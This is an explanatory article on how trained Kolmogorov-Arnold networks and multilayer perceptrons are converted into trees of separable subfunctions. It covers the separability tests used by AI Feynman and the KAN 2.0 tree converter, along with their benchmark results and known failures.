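# Converting Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and multilayer perceptrons into trees of separable subfunctions

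## Neural networks, separable functions and trees

Converting a trained neural network into a tree of separable subfunctions describes what the network computes. The networks considered here take a list of numbers and return one number. The conversion tests for groups of inputs that affect the output independently of the other inputs, or only through a single intermediate quantity. It then draws these groups as a tree, with the inputs at the tips and the output at the root. The best-known software for this is the tree converter in *KAN 2.0* (2024), a paper on the use of neural networks in science. Its tests build on a program from *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) designed to recover physics formulas from tables of data.

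*KAN 2.0* places such a tree between a list of important inputs and a formula in how much information it gives. It argues that physicists can often hope for an equation, but that many systems in chemistry and biology are too complicated for one, so the grouping of the inputs may be the most that a scientist can extract.

### What the two kinds of network compute

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the standard general-purpose network. Each of its hidden nodes takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. With one layer of N hidden nodes, the output is

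f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Training adjusts the weights a and w and the constants b, while σ stays as it is. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z). Two inputs and two hidden ReLU nodes are enough to compute an absolute value:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|

Deeper MLPs feed the outputs of one layer into the next.

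In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), the learning happens on the connections. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, a conference paper whose preprint dates from 2024, put a learnable one-variable function φ on every edge and let the nodes do nothing but add. Node j of the next layer therefore holds

φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(x_n)

Each φ is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces whose coefficients are adjusted during training. For example, a KAN needs only one hidden node to represent exp(sin(πx) + y²). One edge computes sin(πx), another computes y², the node adds them, and the edge to the output applies the exponential. Someone who looks at the three curves can work out the formula.

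Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain equals a two-layer combination of sums and one-variable functions, with 2n + 1 nodes in the middle. But the one-variable functions may be jagged or even fractal, which makes them hard or impossible to learn in practice. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding layers. On a four-input test function with three levels of nesting, their three-layer KAN learned smooth curves, while a two-layer KAN learned strongly oscillating ones and had a higher error.

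Because a plain KAN can only add at its nodes, it has to build products indirectly. When Liu and colleagues trained one on f(x, y) = xy, the edge functions amounted to the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). The plain KAN in *KAN 2.0* arrived at a different identity for the same task, using two squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Both are correct, but neither is easy to recognize in a diagram. *KAN 2.0* therefore adds multiplication nodes, which multiply two or more incoming values and have no adjustable parameters. The extended network learned xy with one multiplication node and linear functions on its edges.

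### Separability and symmetry

Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, A and B, with no variable in common. The tree-building tools look for four properties defined in *KAN 2.0* and, in large part, in its predecessor, *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020).

| Property | Form of the function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive separability | g(A) + h(B) | x₁² + sin(x₂) |
| Multiplicative separability | g(A) × h(B) | x₁² × sin(x₂) |
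| Generalized separability | F(g(A) + h(B)), with F a function of one variable | √(x₁² + x₂²) |
| Generalized symmetry in A | G(h(A), B), with h(A) a single number | x₃(x₁² + x₂² + x₃), where A is (x₁, x₂) |

Udrescu and colleagues use the name "generalized additivity" for the two-variable case of generalized separability.

A sum has generalized separability, the form F(g + h), with an F that leaves its input unchanged. So does a product of positive factors, with the exponential as F, because x₁x₂ = exp(log x₁ + log x₂). Where the factors can be negative, *KAN 2.0* works with the logarithm of the absolute value. But a function can have generalized separability without being a sum or a product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. One example is the length √(x₁² + x₂²), for which F is the square root.

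The outer function is sometimes hard to see. In special relativity, two velocities u and v along the same line, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). This equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which is a function of a sum of one-variable functions. Liu and colleagues first built a five-layer KAN for the formula by hand, then found that training and pruning produced one with two layers. Two layers are enough because the first can compute the sum and the second can apply tanh.

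Generalized symmetry is the loosest of the four properties. If f = F(g(A) + h(B)), then f depends on the variables in A only through g(A), which is what generalized symmetry requires. The converse again fails. The function x₃(x₁² + x₂² + x₃) depends on x₁ and x₂ only through s = x₁² + x₂², so it has generalized symmetry in that pair, but it does not have generalized separability between the pair and x₃. For any function F(g(A) + h(B)), the derivative of F cancels in the ratio of a partial derivative in A to one in B, leaving a function of A times a function of B. Here the ratio of the partial derivatives in s and x₃ is x₃/(s + 2x₃), which does not factor this way.

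Generalized symmetry holds trivially for a group of one variable, because h can return that variable. The property is informative only when the group contains at least two variables and leaves out at least one.

### Gradients, mixed derivatives and the Hessian

Detecting these properties in a network requires some calculus. A function's gradient lists its slope along each input, which is how fast the output changes when only that input changes. A mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how the slope along x₁ changes as x₂ changes. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives, with a row and a column for each input. Its diagonal entries measure curvature along single inputs, and the other entries are the mixed derivatives.

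If ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero everywhere, the slope along x₁ is the same whatever the value of x₂. It is then some function a(x₁) of the first input alone, and accumulating it from zero gives

f(x₁, x₂) = f(0, x₂) + ∫₀^x₁ a(t) dt

The first term depends only on x₂ and the second only on x₁, so the function is additively separable. Conversely, differentiating g(x₁) + h(x₂) with respect to x₁ removes h, and differentiating the result with respect to x₂ gives zero. A zero mixed derivative thus means that the two inputs contribute separately to a sum, though both may strongly affect the output.

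The same check works without derivatives. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), a paper on explaining the joint effects of inputs, evaluates the function at the four corners of a rectangle and computes

f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′)

The result is zero on every rectangle for x₁ + x₂, but it is 1 on the unit square for x₁x₂.

Checking one point or one rectangle is not enough to establish separability. The mixed derivative of x₁²x₂ is 2x₁, which is zero wherever x₁ = 0 and averages to zero over a range symmetric about zero, even though the inputs interact. The usual remedy is to square the derivative before averaging it over many points.

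With more inputs, the zeros of the Hessian show which groups of inputs are additively separable. *Interprebility 5*, a tutorial for the KAN software pykan, applies this test to x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ at 100 random points. The entries for the three multiplied pairs lie between 0.31 and 0.36, all other entries are zero, and the program reports three groups. The raw mixed derivatives for these pairs all equal 1, so the software evidently rescales them. Checking pairs is enough because a non-additive interaction among three or more inputs implies one between every two of them. The same procedure tests for multiplicative separability when applied to log|f|, since the logarithm turns products into sums.

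All this assumes a smooth function, and the small ReLU network for |x₁ + x₂| is not smooth. Its graph is two flat pieces that meet in a fold. Every second derivative is zero away from the fold, and the second derivatives do not exist on it, so a Hessian test at random points would make the function look additive. The four-corner calculation on the square with corners at −1 and 1 gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4 rather than zero, which proves that the function is not additive. Larger ReLU networks also consist of flat pieces, so Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation before they used Hessians to find interacting pixels in image classifiers.

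### The interaction tree

An interaction tree records which inputs combine first and which join later. One of the test functions in *KAN 2.0* is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²)

The tree for sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²) has three leaves, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A module takes x₂ and x₃ and computes the distance r = √(x₂² + x₃²). The root then combines r with x₁ by multiplying sin(x₁) by 1/r. The module reflects generalized symmetry in x₂ and x₃, as well as generalized separability within that pair, and the root reflects multiplicative separability.

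No tree for this function can join x₁ and x₂ first. The change in x₁ needed to offset a given change in x₂ depends on x₃, so no single number computed from x₁ and x₂ could replace both. The tree does not determine the formulas inside the modules. For example, the lower module could output r² instead, and the root module could then take the square root.

Udrescu and colleagues point out that one can draw any function as a tree of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. An interaction tree is coarser and may show only that f(x, y, z) = g[h(x, y), z]. One can draw it without a formula for g or h.

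An interaction tree also differs from a decision tree, the more familiar diagram in machine learning. Each inner node of a decision tree splits the data with a yes-or-no question, such as whether x₂ exceeds 0.5, and each data point follows one path to a leaf that holds a prediction. In an interaction tree, the leaves are the input variables, and every data point uses all the branches.

### Modular functions and modular wiring

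The two KANs that learned xy through different identities compute the same function with different internal structures. *KAN 2.0* therefore distinguishes functional modularity, which is in the input-output function, from anatomical modularity, which is in the wiring. Separability and generalized symmetry are forms of functional modularity, so one can test for them using only the network's outputs and their derivatives with respect to the inputs, without examining the weights or hidden nodes.

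Anatomical modularity means that neurons form clusters with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Artificial neurons have no location, so *KAN 2.0* assigns them positions and swaps neurons to shorten the connections, without changing what the network computes. On a task with ten input bits and five outputs, each depending on its own pair of bits, swapping revealed the modules in both a KAN and an MLP.

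The results were less clear-cut on a second task, which takes the majority of each of three groups of three bits, then the majority of those three values. The KAN's wiring showed this hierarchy even before swapping. The MLP's first layer partly showed the groups, but its overall structure stayed unclear with or without swapping. So a network can compute a modular function even though its wiring shows little of that modularity.

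To find separable structure, Udrescu and colleagues fit an ordinary network for accuracy and then probe its input-output behavior. This should work for any network that is accurate and smooth. Others make the network modular or sparse before they interpret it. Liu and colleagues, for example, penalize active edges during training and then prune the weak nodes. A third option is to skip the search for separability and fit a model that is separable by construction, such as a generalized additive model, which is the sum of a constant and one function of each input.

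## The case for probing any accurate network: the AI Feynman tests

A trained network is a function that anyone can evaluate at inputs of their choice. AI Feynman is based on the premise that such evaluations are enough to find separable structure, provided the network is accurate and smooth. By the same reasoning, it does not matter whether the network is an MLP or a KAN, or how complicated its connections are.

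Udrescu and Tegmark probed a trained network because many tests for structure in symbolic regression, the recovery of formulas from data, need values that the data table does not contain. For example, to check whether f depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, one compares f(x₁, x₂) with f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a). But if one row has x₂ − x₁ = 1.61803, there is usually no other row with exactly that difference. A network trained on the table can supply the missing value. It needs to be accurate only within the range of the data, so they did not mind if it extrapolated badly.

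The idea of splitting a problem before searching for a formula predates AI Feynman. *A divide and conquer method for symbolic regression* (2017) describes a program that checks whether a target function is separable and then fits the parts one at a time. Udrescu and Tegmark saw their main contribution as using neural networks to find such structure.

### Tests that compare outputs

For a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂), the four-corner calculation from the previous section gives zero, so three corners determine the fourth:

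f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂)

On the right-hand side, g(c₁) and h(c₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For a product, one multiplies and divides instead:

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

AI Feynman sets c₁ and c₂ to the mean values of the two inputs. The table below applies both rules to three functions at the point (3, 4), with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1.

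| Function | f(3, 1) | f(2, 4) | f(2, 1) | Sum rule | Product rule | True f(3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 3x₂ | 12 | 16 | 7 | 21 | 27.4 | 21 |
| x₁²x₂ | 9 | 16 | 4 | 21 | 36 | 36 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | 16 | 36 | 9 | 43 | 64 | 49 |

The function (x₁ + x₂)² fails both tests, even though it has generalized separability with squaring as the outer function.

Because the values come from a network, the prediction never matches exactly, even for a separable function. AI Feynman therefore computes the mismatch at every data point, takes the root mean square and divides it by the root mean square of the outputs. It accepts the split if the result is less than ten times the network's validation error, which is its error on data not used in training. Udrescu and Tegmark's networks had validation errors between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ of the typical output, so the cut-off lay between 1% and 0.01%. The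 test misses any interaction too weak to exceed the cut-off, and it gets stricter as the network gets more accurate. With more than two inputs, the program tries every way of dividing them into two groups.

To test for translational symmetry, the program adds the same constant to two inputs and checks whether the output changes. The function (x₂ − x₁)² equals 9 at both (1, 4) and (2, 5), whereas x₁x₂ goes from 4 to 10. The cut-off for this test is seven times the validation error, which Udrescu and Tegmark chose because it gave roughly the best results on their formulas. Similar tests detect pairs of inputs that affect the output only through their sum, product or ratio. If a pair passes, the program replaces it with a single new variable.

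After each success, the program starts again on the resulting smaller problems, which builds up a hierarchy. In the example of Newton's law of gravitation, the data give the force between two bodies for different values of nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Dimensional analysis first reduces these to six dimensionless inputs. Two shift tests then merge pairs of coordinates into differences, and the product rule separates the mass ratio from the other inputs. Polynomial fits solve the two remaining pieces.

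Without the analysis of units, the program used the network six times on this law. It formed three coordinate differences, grouped the gravitational constant with one mass, added the other mass to that group, and split off the group as a factor. These steps amount to an interaction tree, although Udrescu and Tegmark's goal was the formula.

### Tests that compare gradients

The shift tests detect only sums, differences, products and quotients of two inputs. They miss √(x₁² + x₂²), for instance. AI Feynman 2.0 removes this restriction by using the network's gradient.

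If f has generalized symmetry in a group of inputs A, then f = G(h(A), B), where B stands for the other inputs. By the chain rule, for every input xᵢ in A,

∂f/∂xᵢ = G₁(h(A), B) × ∂h/∂xᵢ

where G₁ is the derivative of G with respect to its first argument. The factor G₁ is the same for every input in A. Changing B can therefore stretch, shrink or reverse the part of the gradient that belongs to A, but it cannot turn it onto a different line. This gives the test: hold A fixed, vary B, and check whether the gradient within A stays on one line.

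The reverse also holds, at least locally and where the gradient is not zero. The surfaces in A on which f is constant are perpendicular to the gradient, so if the gradient's direction does not depend on B, these surfaces are the same for every B. One can then label each surface with a number h(A), and f depends on A only through that label. The test therefore shows that a suitable h exists before anyone has found a formula for it.

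For example, the function x₃(x₁² + x₂² + x₃) from the previous section has gradient (2x₁x₃, 2x₂x₃) in x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, this equals (6, 8) when x₃ = 1 and (−12, −16) when x₃ = −2, and both vectors lie on the same line. For the pair x₁ and x₃, the gradient is (2x₁x₃, x₁² + x₂² + 2x₃). At x₁ = x₃ = 1, it equals (2, 3) when x₂ = 0 and (2, 12) when x₂ = 3. These vectors lie on different lines, so x₁ and x₃ do not form a module.

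A network's gradients always wobble a little, so Udrescu and colleagues measure how far they depart from a single line. At each data point, they keep the values in A and borrow the values in B from m other data points. They scale the resulting gradients to length 1, call them v₁ to v_m, and compute

V = 1 − λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of (1/m) Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ

The largest eigenvalue is the average squared projection of the vectors onto the line that fits them best. Because the projections are squared, reversing a vector doesn't change the eigenvalue. V is 0 when all the vectors lie on one line, and for a group of k inputs it is at most 1 − 1/k, because the matrix has k eigenvalues that add up to 1. Udrescu and colleagues describe V in words as one minus the smallest eigenvalue, with a maximum of 1 − 1/m, but their formula yields the largest eigenvalue, and the maximum depends on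 k rather than m.

AI Feynman 2.0 compares groups and selects the one with the smallest median V over the data points, because a small V alone does not prove that a group is a module. For example, the vectors (2, 3) and (2, 12) differ in direction by 24 degrees but give a V of only about 0.04.

To save time, the program checks only groups of up to three inputs. It can still find larger modules in stages, because a group it has merged into one variable can join another group later. But it misses any four-input module that contains no smaller module.

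For functions of two inputs, there is a separate test for generalized additivity, F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)). It uses the ratio of slopes from the previous section, which does not depend on F:

s = (∂f/∂x₁)/(∂f/∂x₂) = g′(x₁)/h′(x₂)

The logarithm of this ratio, u = ln s, is then a function of x₁ minus a function of x₂, which makes it additively separable. Udrescu and colleagues test u with the score

S = |u₁₂|² / (|u₁₁u₂₂| + |u₁₂|²)

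where the subscripts denote second derivatives. S is 0 when the mixed derivative vanishes and never exceeds 1. The program accepts the form if the median of S over the data is below 0.1, a cut-off that Udrescu and colleagues found by trial. For √(x₁² + x₂²), for example, s is x₁/x₂ and u is ln x₁ − ln x₂, so S is 0.

The ratio s already contains first derivatives, so S depends on third derivatives of the fitted function, and the network must approximate these well for the test to work. Udrescu and colleagues therefore warn against activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU. For the plain sum x₁ + x₂, s is constant and S becomes 0/0, but the simpler test for dependence on a sum covers that case.

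### From fixed cut-offs to a ranking

The 2019 program accepted or rejected each property by comparing an error with a fixed multiple of the validation error. Udrescu and colleagues considered such thresholds arbitrary and replaced most of them with comparisons between candidates.

The program first measures the different kinds of structure on a common scale. For a proposed symmetry, it moves from a data point to another point with the same value of h and measures how much the output changes. For a proposed separation, it uses the mismatch at the fourth corner of the rectangle. It then applies only the most accurate simplification and repeats the process on what remains. This greedy strategy keeps the running time roughly proportional to the number of inputs, whereas trying every combination of simplifications would take exponential time. However, one wrong choice early on affects every later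 step.

The program also keeps several formulas for each module. It measures both error and complexity in bits and discards a formula only if another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining formulas form a Pareto frontier. For data on kinetic energy, the frontier contained four formulas, including Einstein's exact expression and the approximation mv²/2, whose complexity is 13.6 bits. When the program joins two modules, it combines their formulas and discards the inferior combinations. The error measure grows only logarithmically with the size of the error, so a few bad data points affect it less than they would a mean squared error.

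This provides a check on how the program grouped the inputs. If the grouping is wrong, the program is unlikely to find formulas for the pieces that are both short and accurate. Someone who wants only an interaction tree, with no formulas inside the modules, does not get this check and relies much more on the tests themselves.

### Results and failures

Udrescu and Tegmark tested the 2019 version of AI Feynman on 100 formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered all of them, while Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection, recovered 71. They then fixed the settings and tried 20 harder formulas from other textbooks. AI Feynman recovered 90% of these and Eureqa 15%.

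These scores are weak evidence of how well the separability test works. Udrescu and Tegmark list the steps behind each solution, and a separability step appears for only one of the 100 formulas, the law of gravitation, and for three of the harder 20. The analysis of units and a brute-force search through short formulas solved most of the rest. When Udrescu and Tegmark switched off the analysis of units, the program relied heavily on the network tests and still recovered 93 of the 100.

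The data also suited the method. The inputs were mostly random numbers between 1 and 5, ranges that *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) criticizes as unrealistic. When inputs vary independently over a box, every corner of a test rectangle lies among the data. If the inputs are correlated, a corner can fall where there are few examples, and Udrescu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be quite inaccurate there.

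The most direct evidence for the gradient tests comes from 12 formulas that Udrescu and colleagues chose for their modular structure before testing them. They include the voltage across parallel resistors, the Wheatstone bridge and the relativistic addition of four velocities. With at most two hours of running time, the 2019 version of AI Feynman solved 5 of the formulas and the new version solved all 12. For the four velocities, with the speed of light set to 1, the new version found that v₁ and v₂ enter only through (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂) and replaced them with that quantity. It merged v₃ in the same way, then solved the remaining two-variable problem by brute-force search. The tests can therefore find the kind of structure they target, but this result doesn't show how common that structure is.

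Udrescu and colleagues also reported a large gain in robustness to noise. They added random errors to the outputs and recorded the highest noise level at which the program still found the formula. It solved 73 of the 100 Feynman problems at 10⁻¹, the highest level they tried. The 2019 version never got beyond 10⁻², and reached that level for only 39 formulas.

AI Feynman did much worse on SRBench, a benchmark that runs many symbolic regression programs under one protocol. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) lists the published rates at which AI Feynman found the correct formula, up to a constant, on 116 Feynman problems. *MorphingNet* (2026) lists how often AI Feynman's formula explained more than 99.9% of the variance on those problems and 14 others.

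| Noise level | Correct formula | More than 99.9% of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.8% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 33.1% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 13.0% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 12% |

The protocols differ, but the gap at the highest noise level is so wide that 73 out of 100 should not be treated as a general measure of robustness. The middle rows matter more for interpreting networks. At a noise level of 0.01, AI Feynman's formulas fit closely on 69% of the problems but were correct on only 13%. A close fit therefore did not guarantee the right expression, though a wrong formula may still group the inputs correctly.

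Some of AI Feynman's failures came from its separability tests. After dimensional analysis, the formula for the power of gravitational waves reduces to a constant times a²(1 + a)/b⁵, a function of a multiplied by a function of b. The fifth power made the outputs vary so widely that the network's errors exceeded the cut-off, and the program missed the split. Brute force would then have needed about two years. Udrescu and Tegmark suggested restricting the range of the inputs or testing the logarithm of the function instead.

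In other cases, the tests succeeded but the search for a formula failed. AI Feynman 2.0 correctly split one function into a factor that depends only on α and a factor of β − 5, but the first factor was too complicated for brute-force search to find, and modularity tests cannot simplify a function of one variable. In another case, it separated two inputs correctly but could not identify tanh, which was missing from its list of basic functions. An interaction tree would have been correct in both cases, so the recovery rates understate how often the tests find the right groups.

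### What later systems kept

Later work treats the tests as a component that other methods can use. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) describes AI Feynman as a way to simplify a problem before searching for a formula, and criticizes its built-in search for requiring a lot of computation and being hard to scale to more variables. *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* (2021) applies AI Feynman to coordinate transformations that a neural network had learned. In one example, the software found that the new time coordinate was a function of the old time plus a function of the radius.

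*A Neural Symbolic Model for Space Physics* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines the approach with a transformer that writes the formulas. The system, PhyE2E, first fits an ordinary network with tanh activations to 200 data points. It then tries a fixed list of outer functions, such as the square root and the logarithm. It undoes each one and checks whether the mixed second derivative with respect to two inputs has a median close to zero over the data points.

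A fixed threshold works poorly here because multiplying a function by 1,000 also multiplies its derivatives by 1,000. PhyE2E sets the threshold at between 2 and 10 times the smallest value it measures for each function. Ying and colleagues report that this improved the share of completely correct splits by 50.61%. But at least one pair of inputs always falls below the threshold and counts as separable, even if all the inputs interact. PhyE2E therefore builds a formula from each candidate split and keeps the best one, much as AI Feynman 2.0 uses its formulas to detect mistakes. A longer list of outer functions reduced the share of formulas that PhyE2E split entirely wrongly from 6.50% to 5.03%.

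PhyE2E also allows groups to overlap. It breaks m√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²) into three pieces, each containing m and one of the B's. The overlap helps in finding a formula, but the result is no longer an interaction tree in which every input is a single leaf.

Deng, Li and colleagues argue in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) that the original tests cover too few forms. The shift tests detect x₁ + x₂ but not x₁ + 2x₂, and x₁x₂ but not x₁x₂². The gradient-direction test avoids this restriction because h can be any smooth function, but it does not identify h, which matters more to someone who wants a formula than to someone who wants a tree. Deng and colleagues also say that AI Feynman cannot recognize a product plus a constant, although Udrescu and Tegmark describe a check for that form.

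They also object that products pass the test for generalized additivity, and they count these as false positives. But a product of positive factors does have this form, as the previous section explained, so the test correctly accepts it. The test just doesn't show whether the module adds or multiplies.

Deng and colleagues extended the rules to coefficients, exponents and shared variables. They tested both sets of rules on formulas built to test ways of merging inputs, using exact derivatives of the true formulas. The extended rules scored 0.78 for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.06 for the AI Feynman rules. With random errors of at most 10⁻⁵ and derivatives estimated from finite differences, the number of formulas that the AI Feynman rules failed to split rose from 41 to 141, and the number for the extended rules rose from 23 to 113. This experiment had no neural network to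 smooth out the errors, so it shows how fragile the rules are when applied to raw values.

Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, keep the tests for additive separability, multiplicative separability and generalized additivity but replace the network. They found that standard networks were too inaccurate for these tests and produced both false positives and false negatives. Their network has exact formulas for its derivatives. After each proposed split, their program refits the whole expression to check whether it still matches the data. For groups that share a variable, they use the rectangle test with that variable held fixed. Given 2,000 training points per formula and the variables' physical units, the program recovered all 120 formulas in the Feynman collection without noise and about half with 10% noise.

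## How the KAN 2.0 tree converter builds a tree

The tree converter in *KAN 2.0* uses tests much like those of AI Feynman, but it stops once it has a tree. It does not search for formulas, replace a group of inputs with a new variable or train another network. The user supplies a function and a sample of input points, and the command plot_tree draws the tree. The function can be a KAN, an MLP or a formula written in Python.

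The code is in a single file of the pykan software, hypothesis.py, and works in two stages. It first sorts the inputs into nested groups, using only the test for generalized symmetry, and these groups fix the shape of the tree. It then tests each module for separability to determine its label. An error in the first stage therefore produces a different tree, while one in the second only mislabels a module.

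### The symmetry test in the software

To check that the gradient within a group A stays on one line, AI Feynman 2.0 borrows the other inputs' values from different data points. The tree converter differentiates the gradient's direction instead. It divides the gradient within A by its length, which gives a unit vector u. For each input i in A and each input j outside A, it then computes

D_ij = median of |∂u_i/∂x_j| × s_i × s_j

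where the median runs over the sample points and s_i is the standard deviation of input i. The group passes if the largest of these numbers is below 0.001.

Both versions test the same property. Differentiation evaluates the network only at the sample points, so it avoids the unfamiliar combinations of inputs that borrowed values can create. But it requires second derivatives of the network, whereas AI Feynman 2.0 needs only first derivatives for this test.

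The score also depends on the units of the inputs. Multiplying by s_j makes sense because it converts a rate of change into the change over a typical distance in x_j. But if all the inputs in the group share a unit, the direction u has no units, so the extra factor s_i gives the score that unit. Suppose all the inputs are lengths and a pair scores 0.5 when they are in metres. In kilometres, the function and the gradient's direction are the same, but the score is 0.0005 and the pair passes. Users can avoid this by rescaling every input to a standard deviation of about 1 before training.

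### From single inputs to nested groups

The program begins with each input as its own group. It takes the first group and tries adding each of the others in order, keeping each addition if the combined group passes the symmetry test. At the end of the list, it stores the result and starts again with the first unused group. Once it has used every group, it begins a new round with the stored groups.

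The process ends when one group contains all the inputs. If a round merges nothing, the program joins all the remaining groups at the root.

The function from the first section, sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), takes two rounds. The program starts with x₁ and tries to add x₂. The ratio of the slope along x₂ to the slope along x₁ is

−tan(x₁) × x₂/(x₂² + x₃²)

which depends on x₃. At x₁ = π/4 and x₂ = 3, for instance, the gradient points along (0.99, −0.12) when x₃ = 4 and along (0.95, −0.32) when x₃ = 0. The pair therefore fails. So does the pair x₁ and x₃, for the same reason, and x₁ stays on its own.

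The program then tries x₂ and x₃. With r = √(x₂² + x₃²), the two slopes are

∂f/∂x₂ = −x₂ sin(x₁)/r³ and ∂f/∂x₃ = −x₃ sin(x₁)/r³

At x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) if sin(x₁) is negative and (−0.6, −0.8) if it is positive. The direction flips where sin(x₁) crosses zero, but its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero everywhere else, so the pair passes. In the second round, x₁ joins the pair at the root. The code automatically passes any set that contains every input, because there are no outside inputs that could change the direction of its gradient.

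*KAN 2.0* illustrates deeper nesting with a function of eight variables:

f = ((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)² + ((x₅² + x₆²)² + (x₇² + x₈²)²)²

MetaBox's documentation page *src.environment.problem.SOO.COCO_BBOB.kan.hypothesis* gives the groups that the program finds from 100 random points. MetaBox is an optimization benchmark that includes a copy of the pykan file.

| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | eight single inputs |
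| After round 1 | (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄), (x₅, x₆), (x₇, x₈) |
| After round 2 | (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), (x₅, x₆, x₇, x₈) |
| After round 3 | all eight inputs |

In the first round, x₁ and x₂ pass the symmetry test as a group, but adding x₃ fails because the importance of x₃ relative to x₁ and x₂ depends on x₄. Tracing the code through all three rounds gives 20 symmetry tests, compared with 246 if it tested every group of two to seven inputs. The code examines only the groups it can reach by adding one existing group at a time, although *KAN 2.0* describes the procedure as a recursive search over groups from two variables up to all of them.

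The automatic pass for the full set could erase a module just below the root. *Interprebility 5* includes an example in which this would happen:

f = ((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)² + x₅²

The first round produces two pairs and leaves x₅ on its own. The second round joins the pairs into a set of four. Adding x₅ in the same round would complete the full set, which the code accepts without testing. The root would then have three branches instead of two, and the module of four inputs would be lost. To prevent this, from the second round onward, if a set has already absorbed at least one other group and lacks only one more, the code stores the set and the last group separately. The input x₅ then joins in the third round.

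### How modules get their labels

In the second stage, the program tests whether the branches that meet at a module are separable. The test for a sum uses the Hessian. For each pair of inputs, the program computes

H_ij = median of |∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j| × s_i × s_j

A division into groups passes if every score between inputs in different groups is below the threshold. The multiplied pairs in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ scored about a third in *Interprebility 5* because of the rescaling, since an input spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.58, whose square is 0.33. Unlike the symmetry score, H_ij does not change with the units of the inputs, because the two standard deviations cancel the input units in the derivative.

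The median limits the influence of extreme points. This helps in the test for a product, which applies the same calculation to log|f|, because the derivatives of the logarithm become huge where f is close to zero. But the median also hides any interaction that is absent from more than half the sample. For example, the function max(0, x₁)² × max(0, x₂)² has an interaction only where both inputs are positive. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only a quarter of the points meet that condition, so the median is zero and the test classifies the function as a sum.

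For generalized separability, the program takes the ratio of slopes for every pair of inputs from different groups and applies the product test to it. *Interprebility 5* demonstrates the difference on

f = sin((x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)(x₅ + x₆))

With the inputs grouped into the three bracketed pairs, the function fails the test for a product because of the sine but passes the test for generalized separability.

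The ratio test depends on third derivatives, like its counterpart in AI Feynman 2.0, although *KAN 2.0* describes all its tests as relying on second derivatives. The ratio test is the slowest part of the procedure. The eight-variable example requires 28 ratio tests, 16 of them at the root. An option in plot_tree skips all the separability tests to save time, but leaves every module unlabelled.

Both modules of sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²) pass. At the lower module, the ratio of the two slopes is x₃/x₂, which is a function of x₃ times a function of x₂. The module therefore has generalized separability. At the root,

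log|f| = log|sin(x₁)| − ½ log(x₂² + x₃²)

The first term contains only x₁ and the second only x₂ and x₃, so the root is a product. In the drawing, the branches of a separable module meet at a point, and a red plus or multiplication sign marks a sum or product at the root. A module that fails every test appears as a plain rectangle.

### Why only the root is a sum or a product

The program looks for sums and products only at the root. At all other modules, the best possible result is generalized separability. The root's output is the output of the function, so its scale is fixed. An inner module passes its output to another module, which can undo any one-to-one change of scale, so the tests cannot determine the scale of the inner module's output.

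For f = x₁ + sin(x₂x₃), with x₂ and x₃ positive, the inner module could multiply its inputs and pass p = x₂x₃ to the root, which then computes x₁ + sin(p). It could also add the logarithms of its inputs and pass q = log x₂ + log x₃ to the root, which then computes x₁ + sin(exp(q)). Both versions give the same output for every input, so we cannot tell from f's outputs whether the inner module multiplies or adds, and the general label covers both.

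A user who suspects a particular formula for an inner module can check it with another command, test_symmetry_var. At each sample point, the command computes the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the proposed formula's gradient. In *Interprebility 5*, the function a√(1 + (b/c)²) depends on b and c only through b/c. All the points had a cosine above 0.9 for the correct guess, b/c, compared with 20% for the wrong guess, bc.

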